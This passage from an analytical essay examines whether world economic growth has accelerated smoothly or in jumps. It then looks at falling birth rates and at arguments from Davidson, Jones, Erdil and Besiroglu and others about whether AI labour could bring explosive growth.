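A rough calculation with Roodman's series illustrates the second problem. GWP grew by 0.52% a year from 1700 to 1820. An old economy growing by 0.1% a year and an industrial one growing by 4% could together produce that average. But by 1820 the industrial part would be so large that total growth would average about 2.5% a year over the next fifty years. Actual growth over those fifty years was 0.84% a year, followed by 2.1% from 1870 to 1913 and 4.9% from 1950 to 1973. The rise took much longer than a simple switch between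 two exponentials allows. Hanson also tried a more flexible way of combining the curves, which can slow the transition.

Garfinkel did not think a transition had to look like a sum of exponentials, especially for the world as a whole, since industry spread unevenly. Potatoes and maize from the Americas had also given population a one-off boost early in the period. Both points are fair, but they make his alternative harder to test, because a transition of unspecified length and shape could fit almost any historical data.

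Roodman argued that if a model is just a curve plus an error term, every curve fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the errors account for whatever the curve misses. To compare two models, researchers have to state in advance how the errors should behave, such as that they should be independent of one another. Garfinkel accepted that he had never set out what would confirm or refute the hyperbolic account. But Roodman's own model is also flawed, because its errors fail the test of independence. The surprisingly high GWP of 1820 led him to say that growth "may be best seen as episodic". Christiano expected Roodman's model to outperform a series of exponentials in a fair comparison, but nobody in the exchange ran one.

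Newer work on productivity provides some support for separate jumps. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, how much an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. He found that it rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages, and that the yearly amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, confirmed across countries that equal amounts fit better than equal percentages. Between steps, percentage growth in productivity therefore falls as its level rises, whereas a hyperbola requires it to rise. In Philippon's account, the long-run acceleration comes entirely from the steps. This evidence covers only productivity since the 17th century, so it can't settle what happened to total output under the first farmers.

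Even if growth comes in separate jumps, the future could still bring drastic change. Hanson noted that each mode had grown much faster than the one before. He suggested that, if the pattern continued, very large changes should be expected within a century and the next mode might double output in days or weeks. Roodman observed that a series of such jumps would be another route to a singularity. Garfinkel thought that, if growth comes in jumps, the chance of at least one more should be above 50%, depending on the forecaster's starting assumptions.

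But two past jumps are very little evidence for the size or timing of a third. Roodman mainly objects that Hanson's model has no theory behind it. Read literally, it implies that the seeds of industry were already present two million years ago and grew exponentially until they became visible. Nothing about the state of the economy explains why a new growth mode should appear, so the model's only reason to expect another is that it has happened before.

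### Growth before and after 1500

Garfinkel and Christiano disagree partly because they asked different questions. Garfinkel wanted to know whether Kremer's theory explains the industrial revolution. Every rival theory also has growth rising after 1500, so only earlier data can distinguish between them. Christiano wanted to forecast the next acceleration, and he measured history in doublings of output rather than in years. GWP doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and about eight times between 1500 and 2019. By that measure, five centuries of better data provide as much evidence as the previous eleven and a half millennia. He agreed that the early figures were too poor to show acceleration. But discarding them also removes some evidence against it, since growth in the series almost stalls in the first millennium CE.

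No plausible error in the data would remove the modern acceleration. Holden Karnofsky, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, treats it as common ground in *a note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. GWP grew by about 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820 and 2.3% a year from 1820 to 2019. For growth to have been as fast in the first period as in the second, GWP in 1500 would have to have been less than $0.5 billion, under a third of Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE. The case for smooth acceleration before 1500 is much weaker, since a 50% error in the population estimate for 1 CE is enough to remove it.

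## Falling birth rates, and whether AI could restart the acceleration

Since about 1960, world growth has been slower than Roodman's model predicts. The best-known explanation is that people began having fewer children as they grew richer. In the feedback that Kremer described, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas. Once birth rates fell, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer led to more people. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised this explanation in a 2019 essay. He pointed out that machines like tractors could do some of the work of the missing people but couldn't invent anything.

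Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20, according to UN figures Roodman cites. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Population growth has more than halved since its peak in 1968. When Roodman fitted his model to population alone, the median explosion year was 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, compared with 2047 for GWP. He thinks falling fertility probably explains the later date. But the model has no mechanism for people to choose smaller families as they get richer, so it can only treat the decline as a series of random shocks that slowed growth, and it still projects that population will eventually become infinite.

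Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break to about 1880, when fertility began to fall in the richer countries. This fits with output per person in the leading economies, which has grown by a fairly steady 2% a year since about 1900. World output kept accelerating until about 1960, but Davidson attributes this to poorer countries catching up.

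The world has several times as many people as it had in 1880, so if people produce ideas, growth should be several times faster. Davidson argues in a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), that if each new idea takes more effort to find than the last, a steadily growing population is only enough to keep growth constant. The birth-rate explanation therefore also depends on how quickly research gets harder.

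### Why harder research matters

Roodman measures this with a number that economists call φ. If φ is zero, a given research budget always adds the same amount to technology. If φ is −3, the same budget adds only an eighth as much after the level of technology doubles. Roodman got his figure of −3 for the United States by converting the results of a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues. Their own method gives about −2.1, because they adjust research spending for the wages of skilled workers, while Roodman adjusts it for consumer prices.

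Roodman's paper gives an exact condition for when an economy is unstable. The following calculation is a simplified version that is not in his paper. Suppose output rises by 1% and people reinvest the gain until every input has adjusted. Capital, skills and population each rise by 1%. In Roodman's illustration, each has an exponent of 0.3 in the production formula, so together they raise output by 0.9%. The remaining 0.1 is the exponent on natural resources, which are fixed. Technology rises by 1/(1 − φ)%, which is 0.25% when φ is −3, and this raises output by another 0.25%. The original 1% has produced a further 1.15%, so each round of reinvestment adds more output than the last, and output explodes.

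If population doesn't respond to output, population's 0.3 drops out, leaving a total of 0.85. Each round is then smaller than the one before, and the acceleration fades. If people can build AI systems that do human work, labour responds to output again and the total returns to 1.15.

| | φ = −3 | φ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Population responds to output | 1.15 | 1.57 |
| Population does not respond | 0.85 | 1.27 |
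| AI labour built from output | 1.15 | 1.57 |

The second column uses a φ of −0.5, the value Roodman chose for his simulations. The total in that column stays above 1 even without population, so falling birth rates would not have stopped the acceleration. With these exponents, falling birth rates stop it only if φ is below −1.5.

This creates a problem for the birth-rate explanation. Roodman's estimate of φ over the last twelve thousand years is about 0.2, far above −1.5. A φ of −3 throughout history would imply a scale effect, B, of only about 0.15, but he estimated 0.55. On these numbers, neither smaller families nor research becoming as hard as it is now would have stopped the acceleration by itself.

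Davidson considered whether harder research ended the acceleration. He concluded that the demographic transition mattered more, and would have ended it even if research had been much easier. The calculations above support this conclusion only down to a certain level of research difficulty, and that level depends on exponents that Roodman chose for illustration.

The same arithmetic implies that, without advanced AI, output per person stops growing if population does. When the total is 0.85, output eventually grows twice as fast as population, so output per person grows at the same rate as population. With Bloom's −2.1, output would grow about four times as fast as population. The multiple is therefore very uncertain, but in both cases growth stops if population stops growing. Davidson gives about 75% weight to the view that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the last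 century. His central estimate of the chance of stagnation, with the world economy doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100, is therefore about 40%.

### AI as a new source of labour

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. With explosive growth, the economy would double every two to three years. Electrification, which took Britain and America about 70 years, would take seven.

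His argument that AI could restart the acceleration starts from an extreme case, in which a company announces robots that can do any task a human worker can, for less money. Firms can invest output in more robots, so labour grows with output, as it did before 1880. The robots also do research, so more output again leads to more labour and more ideas, which raise output further.

He reaches the same conclusion from the models economists use for the steady growth of the last century. In these models, as in Solow's, a shortage of workers limits how much output additional machines can add. If AI systems could operate the machines, this limit would disappear. When economists add this assumption, the models usually predict explosive growth, even if research keeps getting harder.

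The assumption is strong, because AI would have to speed up the automation of a very wide range of tasks in producing goods and services, in research, and in putting new technology to use. Automating a fixed set of tasks gives only a temporary boost to growth.

None of this depends on the date Roodman's model predicts. The model gives even odds that growth will first reach 30% by 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson thinks that's too early, partly because the model puts growth in 2020 at about 7%. When he made it start from 2%, which is typical of leading economies, the median moved to 2110 or later. When he used 3.5%, which was closer to the recent world average, the median moved to about 2075.

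He also has a more basic objection, which is that the fitted model assumes the feedback is already working, when it hasn't been since the demographic transition. The model may be informative about how fast growth would rise once AI restored the feedback, but not about when that will happen.

Davidson estimated the probability of explosive growth by 2100 by multiplying two probabilities. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance that such AI would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. This gives at least 10%, and his central estimate was about 25%. The first probability dates from June 2021, and AI has advanced so much since then that a current estimate should probably be much higher. Progress in AI does less to settle the second, which is a question about economics.

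In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a 2023 review for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Economists have been much more sceptical. In the survey Davidson relied on, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. But the survey didn't mention AI and showed growth rates only for the 20th century to the experts, who rated their own expertise at about six out of ten.

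World growth has shown no sign of accelerating since 2019. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an acceleration in American data and found none, which Davidson accepted as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about twenty years. The lack of early signs is weaker evidence about the second half of the century.

### Karnofsky's essays and Kokotajlo's dates

Holden Karnofsky used the same feedback to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *The Duplicator*, he imagines a machine that makes instant copies of people. In one example, 100 people produce 100 units of output, enough to make ten copies, and have ideas that raise productivity by 5%. The next year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, for a total of 115.5. The numbers grow until the spreadsheet can no longer display them. The machine removes the roughly 20 years it takes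 to raise a worker, and Karnofsky thinks advanced AI could do the same.

Cold Takes' *This Can't Go On* makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on the feedback. If the economy kept growing at its present rate for another 10,000 years, it would run out of atoms in the galaxy. (At 2% a year, it would become about 10^86 times larger.) Growth must therefore slow down, speed up until it hits its limits, or end in disaster. The argument is right, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks steady growth is the natural state of things. But it gives no reason to expect the change this century rather than later in those 10,000 years.

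In his Cold Takes note, Karnofsky concedes that Roodman's extrapolation would need replacing if better data showed that history was a series of separate growth modes. The theoretical case about AI would still hold, because it rests on models of how output responds to labour and research, but it would lose some supporting evidence. He thinks either version of history is enough to answer people who treat a future acceleration as unprecedented. That seems fair if the claim is only that another acceleration is possible.

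In *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, Daniel Kokotajlo used Roodman's model to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, which he defines as AI that would more than double the world economy within four years. Using a ruler on Roodman's graph, he found that gross world product on the median path doubles between about 2037 and 2040, which puts TAI at around 2037. He said at the start that nobody should use the model to predict this, because forecasts based on evidence about AI itself are better. He also noticed that the model's predicted date for the singularity had kept moving later in recent decades.

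### Bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, reviewed Davidson's report and found 30% growth very unlikely. He first addressed Davidson's argument from history, which was that growth had risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise is conceivable. Jones replied that the ratio depends on the ancient figure, which nobody knows well. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and by the same logic 300% would be conceivable. He thought we can be confident only that growth rose by about three percentage points. Davidson partly agreed, but observed that an economist in 1600 could have used this reasoning to rule out 3% growth.

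Jones's main objection is that the things an economy does badly limit its growth. In 2018, a single combine harvester in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Machines like this made corn cheap, and farming shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year without accelerating the economy as a whole. AI could drive every car, but more cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Research would also be held up if testing an AI system's theories required building a new particle collider.

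Jones and Davidson disagreed about how large the gains could be before such bottlenecks took over. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones calculated that income would rise by only 50%, whereas Davidson got a fourfold rise in output. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Davidson used two-thirds. In his formula, Jones's 50% would need an elasticity of about 0.37, below the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for capital and labour in the United States. (That range may not carry over to tasks.)

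Davidson's figure also depends on workers staying in their current tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu let people and equipment move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. In their formula, output at least doubles however severe the bottleneck, and it rises eightfold with Davidson's elasticity. Jones's figure therefore looks too low, unless displaced workers can't do the remaining jobs.

But the growth rate also depends on how long the gain takes. If AI automates 90% of tasks and the elasticity is one-half, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a hundredfold rise in output. Over 18 years that is growth of about 30% a year, but over 40 years it is only 12%. They also assume unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks, though they estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers.

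Davidson suggested that AI could raise output greatly without new inventions, by giving everyone what the rich already have. Some people consume more than $1 million a year, about 100 times average world income, and average income growing 30% a year would reach that level in 18 years. Jones answered that poor countries mostly stay poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would solve those problems. He did find a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a sustained period; 25 years at that rate would make people about 700 times richer.

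### Slow inputs and political resistance

Even if AI could do every job, it would still need chips, power stations and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI worker needing as much computation as a human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year without any improvement in technology, by building more AI workers and the capital for them to use. This estimate is useful because it doesn't depend on φ, but it is sensitive to how much computation the brain does. If the brain does ten times as much as assumed, the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Robots would add to the cost, while cheaper hardware would reduce it.

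Land and energy seem to leave plenty of room for growth. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover less than 2% of habitable land. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, output could grow about a hundredfold before either ran out, which is enough for nearly two decades of growth at 30% a year. It is harder to say how fast anyone can build. China, the usual example of rapid construction, sustained growth of about 10% a year, with peaks near 15%, while copying technology that already existed elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu think it reasonable to expect AI to double that peak rate, but this is a guess, and the case for 30% growth depends heavily on it.

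People may also refuse to accept automation. Jones expects pilots, doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist machines that make their skills worthless, and the owners of aeroplanes to resist whatever replaces aeroplanes. Davidson accepts that this could cause long delays, but he argues that if one country allowed full automation, its economy would grow until other countries copied it or it dominated world output.

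Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and they cite Britain during the industrial revolution as support. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but workers and blueprints left anyway, and by the 1840s it had given up. The precedent is weak, however, because Britain was trying to keep a technology from its rivals while using it freely at home. A government that feared AI would be trying to restrain its own industry, and Britain's experience is little evidence of whether it could.
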